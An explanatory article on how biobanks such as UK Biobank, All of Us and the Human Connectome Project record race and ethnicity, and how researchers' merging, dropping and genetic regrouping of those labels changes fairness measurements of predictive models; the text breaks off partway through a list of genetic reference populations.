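# Race and ethnicity categories in large biobanks and their effect on fairness measurement

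## Race, ethnicity, ancestry and what a fairness measurement compares

Large health and brain-imaging datasets record participants' race or ethnicity. Researchers use these labels to check whether a statistical model, such as one that predicts diabetes, works equally well for different groups. The result is usually a single number, which depends partly on how participants were divided into groups.

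Many of these datasets are biobanks, which are organised stores of human biological samples, such as blood, together with data about the people who gave them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, given in *Lung cancer biobanking in Australia*, requires "extensive associated information" as well as biological material, and this information includes a participant's race or ethnicity. Some biobanks recruit patients with a particular disease, while others, such as UK Biobank, recruit from the general population. UK Biobank enrolled 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, according to IET's *World's largest human imaging project hits milestone of 100,000 body scans*. More than 22,000 researchers in over 60 countries now use its data, by UK Biobank's own count, and they have published more than 18,000 papers. A quirk in how one such dataset labels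 people can therefore affect many studies. The main American counterpart is All of Us, a National Institutes of Health programme that enrols adults of any age. The Human Connectome Project, a group of US brain-imaging studies, is much smaller, but its users face the same problem of interpreting the labels.

### Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry

People often use the terms race, ethnicity and ancestry interchangeably. *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), by an expert committee of the National Academies, tries to distinguish them. It defines race as a social and political system for classifying and ranking people, based on beliefs about shared ancestry and innate biological similarity. Ethnicity also rests on claims of shared heritage, but these mostly concern culture, such as language, dress, food and religion. The committee acknowledged that race and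 ethnicity are less distinct in everyday language than in its definitions.

A person's genetic ancestry consists of the lines through their family tree along which they inherited DNA. Only a small fraction of their distant ancestors passed on any DNA to them. Researchers cannot observe those lines directly, so they measure how similar people's DNA is, cluster people who are similar enough, and name the cluster after something non-genetic that its members tend to share, such as a region. In the form that biobank studies commonly use, a genetic ancestry group is a set of people whose DNA resembles that of a chosen reference population. A name such as "European ancestry" also makes sense only once someone has decided how far back to look, because people living in Europe today, the committee noted, trace much of their genetic ancestry to central Asia and the Middle East only 8,000 years ago.

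Sharma, Mariño-Ramírez and Jordan (2023), in *Race, Ethnicity, and Pharmacogenomic Variation*, tested how closely social labels follow DNA. They used about 6,000 genetic variants that affect drug response to train classifiers to predict which race or ethnicity each participant had chosen, with data from 65,120 participants in All of Us and 31,396 in UK Biobank. The predictions were correct for 92.1% of participants in All of Us and 94.3% in UK Biobank, but for only about 17% of the All of Us participants who had chosen more than one group.

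Sharma and colleagues concluded that race and ethnicity can help doctors to judge drug risks within these two countries. The National Academies committee was stricter, saying that researchers should not use race as a stand-in for human genetic variation. The disagreement is limited, because Sharma and colleagues accept that the categories fit global genetic diversity badly and defend them only as local markers, shaped by who migrated to each country. Their accuracy figures also do not show how genetically uniform each group is. The Asian participants in All of Us formed two genetic clusters, one South Asian and one East Asian, and a classifier can learn to predict the same label for both.

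### How Britain and the United States draw the lines

The UK asks one question, about ethnic group. The census table *TS021 Ethnic group* defines this as the group that the person filling in the form feels they belong to, which may be based on culture, family background, identity or physical appearance. The 2021 form for England and Wales has 19 tick-boxes, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) sorts into five main categories. "Indian", "Chinese" and "Caribbean" are detailed groups, which many papers call granular. "Asian" and "Black" are broad, or coarse, groups that each combine several detailed ones.

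The subgroups within a broad category are seldom the same size. Of the 5.5 million people in the census's Asian category, about 34% were Indian and 8% Chinese. In an average over a sample with those proportions, Indian participants as a group would have about four times the weight of Chinese participants.

The United States has traditionally asked people one question about their race and another about whether they are Hispanic or Latino, so a Hispanic person can be of any race. The National Academies committee called this arrangement unusual because it recognises only one ethnicity. The 2021 Canadian census, by contrast, gave respondents more than 500 examples of ethnic or cultural origins.

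Changes to how the US and British governments ask about race and ethnicity will not alter the answers that biobank participants have already given. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) replaced separate questions on race and ethnicity with a single question that allows several answers, and added a category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. Agencies have until 2029 to comply, and the Census Bureau has shelved its plan to adopt the new question in its largest survey in 2027, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). The administration has since proposed to leave race and ethnicity out of the 2030 census. In mid-November, Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expected the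 rule to be finalized, though perhaps with those questions restored. The British standard is also under review, and the Government Statistical Service (2025) plans to publish a new one in spring 2027.

The category "Asian" has changed in both the US and the UK. The first US federal standard, issued in 1977, had a single category for "Asian or Pacific Islander", which the government split in 1997 (Congressional Research Service, *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, 2026). In England and Wales, the 2001 census listed Chinese people under "Chinese or other ethnic group", and the 2011 census moved them into the Asian category (UK government, *Ethnic groups*). UK Biobank had finished recruiting by then and keeps Chinese separate, so its "Asian" participants mainly have roots in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. In All of Us, "Asian" includes both South and East Asians.

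It also matters who supplies the label. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish labels that people choose for themselves, labels that someone else assigns, perhaps from a photograph, and labels that a statistical method infers from other data. They think self-classification probably gives the most accurate labels but leaves the most blanks, because some people decline to answer. Under the 1977 US standard, officials were to place people of mixed background in the category that best matched their "recognition" in their community. Self-identification has been the preferred method since 1997. UK Biobank and All of Us both rely on self-reported race or ethnicity, but participants choose from a list of categories, which limits what they can report.

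### A fairness measurement, step by step

Fairness has many meanings in law and philosophy. For a predictive model, researchers commonly reduce it to a comparison of performance, and they carry out the comparison in four steps:

1. Choose a model.
2. Choose a measure of how well it works.
3. Choose a set of groups and assign each person to one of them.
4. Compute the measure separately in each group, then summarise the differences.

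The performance gap is the difference between groups on the chosen measure. Its size depends on the measure, so the common measures need exact definitions.

Suppose a model flags people as likely to develop diabetes within ten years. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 develop it, so the base rate (the share of the group with the outcome) is 10%. The model flags 80 of those 100 people and 90 of the 900 who do not develop it.

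*Accuracy* is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly. Here the model flagged 80 people who became ill and did not flag 810 who stayed well, so its accuracy is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. A useless model that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 90%, so accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. A false positive may lead to an unnecessary blood test, while a false negative may leave someone untreated for years. The false negative rate is also based on fewer people, because only the 100 of the group's 1,000 members who became ill count towards it.

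Many models produce a score instead of a yes or no, and both error rates depend on the cut-off chosen for flagging a patient. The *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two people who develop diabetes have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three people who don't develop it have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The person who develops diabetes has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

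*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. If a model predicts a 20% risk of diabetes for each of 200 people, about 40 of them should develop it. If 60 do, the observed risk is 30% and the model is badly calibrated for those people. AUROC does not detect this problem because it depends only on how the model ranks people. Halving every score in a group would leave the group's AUROC unchanged, but it would make a well-calibrated model understate each member's risk by half. A model can therefore show no gap between two groups on AUROC and a large gap on calibration.

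### From several groups to one number

With more than two groups, researchers need some way to condense the results. Write *M(g)* for the value of the measure in group *g*, *E(g)* for an error rate in that group, *K* for the number of groups and *A* for the plain average of *M(g)* across groups. The usual summaries are:

- largest gap = highest *M(g)* − lowest *M(g)*
- ratio of worst to best error = highest *E(g)* ÷ lowest *E(g)*
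- standard deviation across groups = √( sum of (*M(g)* − *A*)² ÷ *K* )

Suppose the false negative rates in four groups are 10%, 12%, 14% and 20%. The largest gap is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. The average is 14%, and the standard deviation comes to about 3.7 points. (Some researchers divide by *K* − 1, which raises it to 4.3.)

These summaries can lead to different conclusions. Error rates of 1% and 2% also have a ratio of 2, but the gap is only one percentage point. The ratio of the corresponding accuracies, 99% and 98%, is 1.01, which makes the two groups look almost equal. The largest gap and the ratio depend only on the two extreme groups, so one badly measured group can determine the result. The standard deviation uses every group, but in this form it gives a group of 200 people the same weight as a group of 200,000.

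### The groups are a choice too

The third step gets less attention than the others. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues found that researchers in the field had largely left their racial categories unquestioned, even in its most famous dispute, over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black and white defendants received high scores at different rates, and the tool's maker contested the analysis. Both sides used records from a Florida sheriff's office. Those records treated "Hispanic" as a race and had no category for Pacific Islanders, and ProPublica's own data journalist did not know how the county had determined each defendant's race.

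Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed replacing official categories with race-like groups that an algorithm would derive from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues object that people are treated according to race as society understands it, so a substitute could miss the harm that a fairness check is meant to find. This objection is stronger when the concern is discrimination than when a model fails because bodies, diets or genes differ, in which case a narrower group or a genetic one may be more informative.

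Statisticians combine small groups into broader ones to make their figures more reliable or to protect people's identities, according to *Ethnic groups*. Any step that merges, moves or drops recorded labels before the analysis is a regrouping, and it can change the result even if the model stays the same.

A model's measured fairness gap can change with how patients are grouped, even when the patients and the model's errors stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Indian and Chinese patients in Chicago all tick "Asian", and that the diabetes model misses 10 of the 100 Indian patients who will develop the disease and 15 of the 50 Chinese patients who will. Its false negative rate is 10% for Indian patients, 30% for Chinese patients and 16.7% for the two groups combined. If the rate for White patients is 15%, a researcher who compares White with Asian patients will report a gap of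 1.7 percentage points, while one who separates Indian and Chinese patients will report a gap of 20 points between those two groups. The larger figure is not necessarily the better one, because the Chinese rate is based on only 50 people, and four fewer misses would cut it from 30% to 22%. The example also doesn't show how much the choice of groups matters in real data.

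## How the datasets ask about and record race and ethnicity

Researchers can compare only the groups that a dataset lets them tell apart. UK Biobank separates Indian from Pakistani participants, while the Human Connectome Project puts people of Indian, Chinese and Native Hawaiian descent under one label. Researchers can merge detailed labels later, but they need other information, such as DNA, to split a broad one.

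### UK Biobank's two-step question

UK Biobank asked about ethnicity on a touchscreen at its assessment centres. The question was "What is your ethnic group?", according to *Ethnic differences in the association between depression and chronic pain*, and participants first chose a broad answer such as "White", "Chinese" or "Asian or Asian British". Most broad answers led to a second list of narrower options. The "British Indian" participants in *NMR metabolomic profiles in white British and British Indian vegetarians and non-vegetarians*, for example, chose "Asian or Asian British" and then "Indian".

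UK Biobank stores each participant's answer in field 21000 as a numeric code. The codes form a hierarchy, which is set out in UK Biobank's *initial ethnic background tree*. "Asian or Asian British" is 3 and the options below it run from 3001 to 3004, so the first digit of a four-digit code identifies the broad group. The counts in the table come from *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) and cover the 499,877 participants aged 40 to 69 who named an ethnic group.

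| First answer (code) | Second answer (code) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| White (1) | British (1001), Irish (1002), any other white background (1003) | 472,837 |
| Mixed (2) | White and Black Caribbean (2001), White and Black African (2002), White and Asian (2003), any other mixed background (2004) | 2,958 |
| Asian or Asian British (3) | Indian (3001) | 5,951 |
| | Pakistani (3002) | 1,837 |
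| | Bangladeshi (3003) | 236 |
| | Any other Asian background (3004) | 1,858 |
| Black or Black British (4) | Caribbean (4001), African (4002), any other Black background (4003) | 8,066 |
| Chinese (5) | None | 1,574 |
| Other ethnic group (6) | None | 4,560 |

Some participants have only a one-digit code from the first four groups. They chose a broad answer but have no narrower one on file, perhaps because they skipped the second question. For example, a code of 3 means that the participant identified as Asian and that nothing more is known. A code of 5 is a complete answer because "Chinese" had no second list, so discarding one-digit codes as incomplete also removes every Chinese participant.

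Fry and colleagues have no separate row for the bare answers, but their rows add up to the full 499,877, so the bare answers must be counted in other rows. Those of Asian participants are probably in the row for "any other Asian background". That row is already hard to interpret because UK Biobank has no code for Sri Lankan, Japanese or Filipino, so people from all three backgrounds may share its code, 3004. The row contains 1,858 people, slightly more than the Pakistani group and 19% of the Asian category. The category is mainly South Asian, but the label for this row does not establish which part of Asia a person's family came from.

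"Other ethnic group" is even vaguer, and it is almost three times the size of the Chinese group. Arab and Iranian participants have no code of their own and could reasonably have chosen it. Each participant could give only one answer, and all three of the specific mixed options include White. Someone whose parents came from two different minority groups, such as Indian and Chinese, therefore had to choose one parent's group or "any other mixed background".

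Participants could also answer "Do not know" (coded −1) or "Prefer not to answer" (−3). Fry and colleagues excluded 2,778 people in the eligible age range who gave one of these answers or no answer. They make up about 0.6% of the cohort, but there are nearly twelve times as many of them as Bangladeshi participants.

UK Biobank repeats the question at later visits, and field 21000 can hold answers from four visits. UK Biobank's *Ethnic background*, the public description of the field, listed 558,114 answers in April 2024. By August 2025 there were 586,929 answers from 501,067 participants. That is 85,862 more answers than participants, so at most about 17% of participants had answered more than once. Researchers have to decide which answer to keep when a participant has several.

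### How many people are in each group

Published figures for the ethnic makeup of UK Biobank differ. Some put Chinese participants at 0.9% of the cohort and "Other" at 0.4%, while Sharma and colleagues put the Chinese share at 0.3%. Counts by Fry and colleagues, several of whom worked for UK Biobank, confirm the lower figure, with 1,574 Chinese participants among 499,877 (0.3%). In those counts, 0.9% is the share in "Other ethnic group" and 0.4% is the share in "any other Asian background", so someone may have misread the rows of a table. The smaller sample in *Association between ethnic background and COVID-19 morbidity, mortality and vaccination in England* has the same pattern, with 1,324 Chinese participants and 3,964 in the "Other" group among 405,541 people.

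A researcher who planned a fairness check using the incorrect 0.9% figure would expect about 4,500 Chinese participants and find about a third as many.

Genetic studies of UK Biobank divide the White group, which Fry and colleagues did not do. Bycroft, Freeman and colleagues (2018) reported in *The UK Biobank resource with deep phenotyping and genomic data* that 88.26% of the 488,377 participants with genetic data, about 431,000 people, were "British". Diaz-Papkovich, Zabad and colleagues (2026) reported in *Topological stratification of continuous genetic variation in large biobanks* that another 5.8%, or roughly 28,000, were Irish or had another white background.

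Estimates of how many participants belong to a minority also vary. Fry and colleagues' table implies 27,040 people outside the White group. Bycroft and colleagues counted about 22,000 who reported a background outside Europe, and Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues counted 28,814 outside the British, Irish and other white categories. The samples differ slightly, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from how each team treated people who answered "Mixed" or "Other" or gave no answer.

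UK Biobank's minority groups are small partly because of who volunteered. The project invited 9.2 million people living within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. It did not record the ethnicity of those who declined, so nobody can calculate response rates by ethnic group. Fry and colleagues instead compared participants with people of the same age in the census. White people made up 94.6% of UK Biobank, close to the 2001 census figure (94.5%) but higher than the 2011 figure (91.3%).

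The shortfall differs greatly between the Asian groups. UK Biobank has about two-thirds of the Chinese participants it would have if it matched the 2011 census, a little over 60% of the Indian participants, 36% of the Pakistani participants and 14% of the Bangladeshi participants. As a result, Indians make up 60% of UK Biobank's Asian category but 44% of the same category in the census. A single error rate for "Asian" participants in UK Biobank is therefore closer to the error rate for Indian participants than it would be in a representative sample of British Asians.

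Ethnic minorities make up an even smaller share of the participants who have had a brain scan. By December 2015, UK Biobank had invited 33,367 participants for imaging and scanned 7,334. Of those scanned, 3.1% belonged to an ethnic minority, compared with 5.4% of the whole cohort, according to *Factors associated with potentially serious incidental findings and with serious final diagnoses*.

A much larger set of scans has the same problem. Honnorat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of machine learning brain aging biomarkers*, trained models to predict age from brain activity and used scans from 37,929 UK Biobank participants. Of these, 34,587 were labelled British, 975 Irish, 271 Indian, 167 Caribbean, 124 African, 111 Chinese and 60 Pakistani. The remaining 1,634 had another label or none.

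The balance between groups is also different in the scanned sample. This set of scans covers about 7.6% of the full cohort and 7.1% of its Chinese participants, but only 4.6% of its Indian participants and 3.3% of its Pakistani participants. UK Biobank as a whole has 3.8 Indian participants for each Chinese one, while the scanned sample has 2.4. If a researcher merged Indian and Chinese participants into one group, Chinese participants would make up a larger share of it in a brain-imaging study than in a study of the full cohort, even though both studies used the same codes.

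UK Biobank has since scanned 100,000 people. If the proportions have stayed the same, the complete set contains around 290 Chinese and 160 Pakistani participants.

### The Human Connectome Project's six options

The Human Connectome Project's Young Adult study has far fewer participants and a much shorter list. The Human Connectome Project's *HCP-YA Data Dictionary* has one variable for race, with six possible values:

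- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander
- Black or African American
- White
- More than one
- Unknown or not reported

A second variable, called ethnicity, records a person only as Hispanic or Latino, not Hispanic or Latino, or not reported. Neither variable has more detailed subcategories. A Korean American and a Samoan have the same race code. All participants of mixed background also share a single code, whichever races they would have named.

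Researchers can merge UK Biobank's labels to roughly match this list, but they can't recover UK Biobank's finer labels from the Connectome Project's. Any comparison of "Asian" participants in the two datasets therefore has to use the coarser categories. Even these don't match, because UK Biobank has no code for Pacific Islanders and codes Chinese participants separately from other Asian participants.

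The Human Connectome Project shares its brain images with anyone who registers and accepts its terms, but it restricts access to participants' race and ethnicity. These variables are "Tier 1 Restricted", a level that the project's *Quick Reference* describes as "potentially identifying but non-sensitive information". Researchers must apply for them and show a legitimate interest in them. A team with ordinary access can therefore train a model on the scans and publish its overall accuracy, but cannot check whether the model works equally well for Black and White participants.

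The Human Connectome Project's *Summary Demographic Data for HCP Young Adult* presents the demographic make-up of the 1,206 participants as graphs, and anyone who needs to know which participant belongs to which group has to apply. The project restricts this information because it recruited twins along with their siblings, so a few details about a family could be enough to identify its members. A group that makes up 5% of the sample has only about 60 members.

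### Where the two lists came from

UK Biobank's list is almost a copy of the one in the 2001 census, the most recent census when recruitment began in 2006. On the census form, which the World Bank reproduces in its data library, people answered the question "What is your ethnic group?" by choosing one of five sections and then ticking a box. The first four sections were White, Mixed, Asian or Asian British, and Black or Black British, with the same boxes that UK Biobank later used. The categories reached UK Biobank through the National Health Service (NHS), which adopted them from the census for its own records, according to *Vitamin D and socioeconomic deprivation mediate COVID-19 ethnic health disparities*.

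People who ticked an "any other" box on the census form could write in their background, but UK Biobank's tree has only fixed codes. UK Biobank also split the form's fifth section, "Chinese or other ethnic group", into two answers.

The census moved Chinese people into the Asian category in 2011, but this change was not adopted in all health records. OpenCodelists' *ethnicity (SNOMED)*, which researchers use to convert codes in medical records into ethnic groups, still has a category for "Chinese or Other Ethnic Groups". A Chinese woman in Leeds could therefore be classified as "Chinese" in UK Biobank, "Other" in a study based on her medical records and "Asian" in the latest census.

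Under the current census definition, UK Biobank's Asian category would grow from 9,882 people to 11,456, of whom 14% would be Chinese. A paper that reports results for "Asian" participants in UK Biobank could be using either definition, and readers can often tell which only from the number of participants.

The British question still asks for a single answer. The Government Analysis Function's *Ethnicity harmonised standard* recommends that surveys in England ask people to choose the one option that "best describes" their ethnic group or background. The replacement standard planned for 2027 could change this for future studies.

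The Connectome Project's list mixes two American federal standards. It groups Asians and Pacific Islanders together, as the 1977 standard did, although the government had split that category well over a decade before the project released its data. The "More than one" option reflects the 1997 standard, which allowed people to choose several races.

A new study that followed the 2024 revision, which combines race and ethnicity in a single question, would have yet another list of categories. Federal agencies have until 2029 to adopt that question, so American datasets will probably keep using the older categories for some time. Those that do switch will be harder to compare with the Connectome Project.

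### Two larger and newer cohorts

All of Us also follows the American categories but recruited a much more diverse group. In the 2022 data that Sharma and colleagues used, 54.0% of participants were White, 19.6% Black, 15.9% Hispanic and 3.1% Asian, and another 3.6% had chosen several groups. By their count, UK Biobank was 94.4% White.

The contrast is smaller for Asian participants. UK Biobank's Asian and Chinese groups together make up 2.2% of the cohort, compared with 3.1% in All of Us. All of Us mainly adds large Black and Hispanic groups, and UK Biobank has no Hispanic category. The diversity of All of Us therefore improves the precision of results for Asian participants less than the headline figures suggest.

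Our Future Health, a British research programme open to adults of all ages, has data on 1,929,744 participants, nearly four times as many as UK Biobank, and its ethnic groups are much larger. Its published list of ethnicity categories separates Polish from other white participants and includes a category for Arabs. The next table compares its Asian groups with those in UK Biobank.

| Group | UK Biobank | Our Future Health | Share of Our Future Health | Share of UK adults, 2021/22 censuses |
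|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 5,951 | 49,631 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Chinese | 1,574 | 20,485 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Other Asian | 1,858 | 17,871 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Pakistani | 1,837 | 14,001 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Bangladeshi | 236 | 4,521 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Our Future Health's Bangladeshi group is 19 times as large as UK Biobank's, and its Chinese group is 13 times as large. For many purposes, these groups are large enough to study separately. The mix of participants still differs from the country's population. Chinese adults are more common in Our Future Health than in the census, while Pakistani adults are only a third as common and Bangladeshi adults about a quarter as common. Chinese participants make up 19% of the five groups combined, compared with 14% in UK Biobank.

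The makeup of the Black category also differs between the British cohorts. Our Future Health has 18,431 African and 7,863 Caribbean participants. In the UK Biobank scans that Honnorat and colleagues analysed, Caribbean participants outnumbered African ones by 167 to 124. A model that worked less well for one of these groups would have a different error rate for "Black" participants in each dataset.

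Our Future Health has physical measurements from a clinic for 75.5% of participants and data from its main genetic test for 40.2%. The group sizes in its table are therefore upper limits for any particular study.

### How consistently people are recorded

All of these counts rest on the assumption that people would give the same answer if asked again. A 2007 study by Simpson and Bola Akinwale, as summarised by the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, compared people's answers in the 1991 and 2001 censuses. The White category was stable, but 7–9% of people in the Asian group in 1991 had moved to another group by 2001, as had 23% of people in both the Caribbean and the African group.

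Few of these people seem to have changed how they saw their ethnicity. Simpson and Akinwale attribute much of the movement between categories to an unreliable question. Some categories were ambiguous, and statisticians had filled in some missing answers with estimates. UK Biobank's question closely resembles the 2001 one, so its categories may also be ambiguous, but its missing answers were not filled in with estimates.

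The Clinical Practice Research Datalink collects anonymised records from general practitioners (GPs). *Completeness and usability of ethnicity data* reports that the 5.2 million patients registered on the day of the 2011 census had a very similar ethnic make-up to the census population. But only 42% of the patients in the analysis had any record of their ethnicity.

The match with the census is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns only totals. If a clinic recorded 100 Indian patients as Pakistani and 100 Pakistani patients as Indian, the totals would be correct but 200 labels would be wrong. Studies that compare several records for the same person can detect such errors. Among nearly 47 million people in England with an ethnicity in their hospital records, 38% had conflicting entries. That share falls to 19% when "not stated" is not counted as an ethnicity.

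Many of the conflicts involve the vague options. In GP records, the most common mismatch between two minority codes was "any other Asian background" in one entry and "any other ethnic group" in another, which moves the person out of the broad Asian category. Other frequent pairs were African with "any other Black background" and Indian with "any other Asian background", which change only the detailed label within the same broad group.

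GP records appear to be a better source than hospital records. *South Asian, Black and White ethnicity* used the GP record when the two conflicted, on the grounds that it reflects the population more closely. Neither source is a perfect guide to UK Biobank, whose participants chose their own answers on a screen. Staff may fill in a hospital record without asking the patient, so the hospital figures probably overstate how often self-reported answers change.

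Wrong labels tend to make a performance gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a model misses 10% of diabetes cases among Indian patients and 30% among Chinese patients, and both groups have the same number of cases. If one in ten cases in each group is labeled as the other group, the measured miss rates will be 12% and 28%, and the gap of 20 percentage points will appear as 16.

Coding errors distort small groups most, because a rare error in a large group can add many people to a small one. If one in 2,000 of UK Biobank's White participants were coded as Bangladeshi by mistake, that would be about 236 people, as many as the whole recorded Bangladeshi group. The two-step question makes this error unlikely, since a participant would have to choose wrongly twice. It does less to prevent confusion between neighbouring options on the second list.

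UK Biobank's repeat answers are the most relevant evidence on this point, and researchers have used them to clean their data. In *Exome-wide analysis implicates rare protein-altering variants in human handedness*, participants who had answered at several visits kept their label only if they chose the same broad group each time. Someone who answered "Indian" at one visit and "any other Asian background" at the next would pass this check, so it doesn't measure how stable the detailed labels are.

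## How researchers merge, move and drop the recorded labels

Before comparing groups, researchers often change the labels that participants gave. They do this in four ways, sometimes several at once:

- They merge detailed groups into a broad one. Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants become "South Asian", for example.
- They move a group to a different heading, such as from "Chinese" to "Other".
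- They drop people from the analysis, typically because a group is very small, a label is vague or an answer is missing.
- They replace the recorded label with a genetic ancestry group.

There are sensible reasons for each, but researchers with the same aim can still sort the same people differently.

### Merging groups and moving them

Researchers often merge groups to get larger samples or to match the categories that other studies use. *Ethnic disparities in mortality among overweight or obese adults* (Iyen, Vinogradova and colleagues, 2022) used the health records of 193,528 people in the UK. Hospitals and GPs had recorded ethnicity with different lists, so the researchers combined both into White, Asian and Black, with the stated aim of comparability. They found that, after adjustment for other risk factors, Asian adults developed type 2 diabetes at about 2.2 times the rate of White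 adults.

The researchers wrote that their categories came from the 2001 census, but their Asian group includes Chinese patients, which matches the 2011 census. A reader who looked up the 2001 categories would wrongly conclude that the diabetes figure excludes Chinese people.

Genetic similarity is another reason for merging. The dementia study *South Asian, Black and White ethnicity* used similar health records, but its researchers put only Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients in their South Asian group. They cited research in which people from the same region tended to share uncommon genetic variants. They moved Chinese patients, Arab patients and anyone recorded as "other Asian" to "Other". Genetic similarity can justify separating Chinese patients from Indian patients, but not combining Chinese patients with Arab patients. The paper's introduction also counts Sri Lankans as South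 Asian, but the records have no code for them, so a Sri Lankan patient recorded as "other Asian" would have ended up in "Other" instead of the South Asian group.

A new name can also make a group sound wider than it is. Sigurdsson, Gräf and colleagues (2025), in *Complex genetic effects linked to plasma protein abundance in the UK Biobank*, used participants' own answers to sort them into five groups: White, South Asian, East Asian, African and Caribbean. Everyone in the "East Asian" group had chosen "Chinese". Anyone recorded as "any other Asian background", such as a Japanese or Filipino participant, was in none of the five groups.

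Researchers can also adopt a regrouping built into the software they use. R-ukbiobank's *R/ethnicity.R* (2022) is an R function that reduces each UK Biobank participant's answers to one broad group. It compares the answers from up to three visits and returns "Other" if the broad groups differ. Someone who chose "Indian" at one visit and "White and Asian" at the next becomes "Other".

The function's short description mentions this rule. It doesn't mention that the code also puts Chinese participants, people who declined to answer and people with no answer in "Other", or that it renames the whole Asian category "South-Asian". Based on Fry and colleagues' counts, the "Other" group would contain about 8,900 people, not counting those who gave inconsistent answers. Only about half of the 8,900 chose "Other ethnic group", so an error rate for the group would be hard to interpret.

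### Dropping people

Researchers most often exclude people because their group is small. The UK Biobank study *Vitamin D and socioeconomic deprivation mediate COVID-19 ethnic health disparities* kept only the three largest groups, Asian, Black and White, and excluded Chinese, Mixed and Other participants. In the full cohort, the excluded groups have 9,092 members, about a third of everyone outside the White category.

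Chinese participants did not meet the cutoff for inclusion only because UK Biobank lists them separately. They would have stayed in the analysis if the researchers had first merged them into the Asian category, as the current census does. The order in which researchers merge and drop groups can therefore determine who is studied.

Honnorat and colleagues used a milder form of dropping in their brain-ageing study, which tested whether the difference between a person's real age and the age predicted from brain activity varied by ethnic group. Their UK Biobank sample included only six Bangladeshi participants, so they did not test Bangladeshis as a separate group but still counted all six as Asian. This keeps them in the study, but they are only about 1% of the 564 people in that category, so the result for Asian participants provides almost no evidence about Bangladeshis.

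Honnorat and colleagues found no significant differences between groups, but they ran the tests separately for men and women, which left only 17 Pakistani women.

They also handled mixed backgrounds unusually, counting 116 people in more than one broad category. UK Biobank accepts one answer per visit, so these participants had probably chosen an option such as "White and Asian" or changed their answer between visits. Counting them twice avoids dropping them but makes the groups overlap.

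Missing labels are a different problem, because people without one may differ from everyone else. In the dementia study, 322,441 of the 1,189,090 patients (27%) had no recorded ethnicity. The study's counts imply that about 4% of them developed dementia, compared with about 16% of patients whose ethnicity was known. People who rarely see a doctor are probably less likely to have an ethnicity or a diagnosis on file.

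Dropping patients without a label raises the base rate of dementia in the sample from 12.6% to 15.8%. A risk model that is well calibrated for all the patients could then appear to underestimate risk. The researchers left the unlabelled patients out of their main analysis but repeated it with statistical estimates of the missing ethnicities.

### Where the same person ends up

The next table compares these regroupings. It also includes *Revisiting the genetic support of leukotriene pathway drug targets* (St-Laurent, St-Pierre and colleagues, 2026), a study of genes and heart disease that grouped people partly by their DNA.

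| Source | Data | Chinese participants | African and Caribbean participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vitamin D and socioeconomic deprivation mediate COVID-19 ethnic health disparities* | UK Biobank | A group of their own, excluded from the analysis | Merged as Black |
| Honnorat and colleagues | UK Biobank | Merged into Asian, and also tested as a group of their own | Merged as Black, and also tested separately |
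| Sigurdsson and colleagues | UK Biobank | Relabelled "East Asian" | Kept as two groups |
| St-Laurent and colleagues | UK Biobank | "East Asian", if their DNA fits | Merged as "African", if their DNA fits |
| R-ukbiobank | UK Biobank (software) | Placed in "Other" | Merged as Black |
| Iyen and colleagues | Health records | Merged into Asian | Merged as Black |
| *South Asian, Black and White ethnicity* | Health records | Placed in "Other", with no separate results | Merged as Black |

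These researchers classified African and Caribbean participants more consistently than Chinese participants. Most merged the two into one broad group, nearly always with the same name, although the ratio of African to Caribbean participants differs between datasets.

The five UK Biobank regroupings treat Chinese participants in four different ways, although they all start from the same list of answers.

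### Replacing the label with a genetic group

Merging, moving and dropping all start from what participants said about themselves. Genetic replacement starts from their DNA, and it usually has four steps:

1. Choose reference populations, which are sets of people whose background is already known.
2. Measure how closely each participant's DNA resembles each reference population.
3. Set a cut-off for how close the resemblance must be.
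4. Assign the people who meet the cut-off and leave out the rest.

Researchers commonly measure genetic resemblance in two ways. They can estimate admixture proportions, which are the shares of a person's DNA attributed to each reference population and add up to 100%. They can also compute principal components, which condense hundreds of thousands of genetic variants into a few coordinates. People with similar DNA appear close together when these coordinates are plotted, and researchers can draw boundaries around the clusters.

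UK Biobank provides its own genetic grouping, but the code list, *Ethnic Grouping*, has only one entry, "Caucasian". Researchers generally call the people with this code "white British", because they described themselves as White and British and clustered closely together on the principal components. Everyone else is unlabelled, including Irish and Polish participants as well as Indian and Caribbean ones.

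Constantinescu, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for research into continental ancestry groups of the UK Biobank*, set out to sort the 78,296 people outside this white British set. They took one reference population for each of four regions from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection of DNA from around the world:

- Yoruba people in Ibadan, Nigeria, for Africa
- British people in England and Scotland for Europe
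- Indian Telugu people in the UK for South Asia
- Southern Han Chinese people for East Asia

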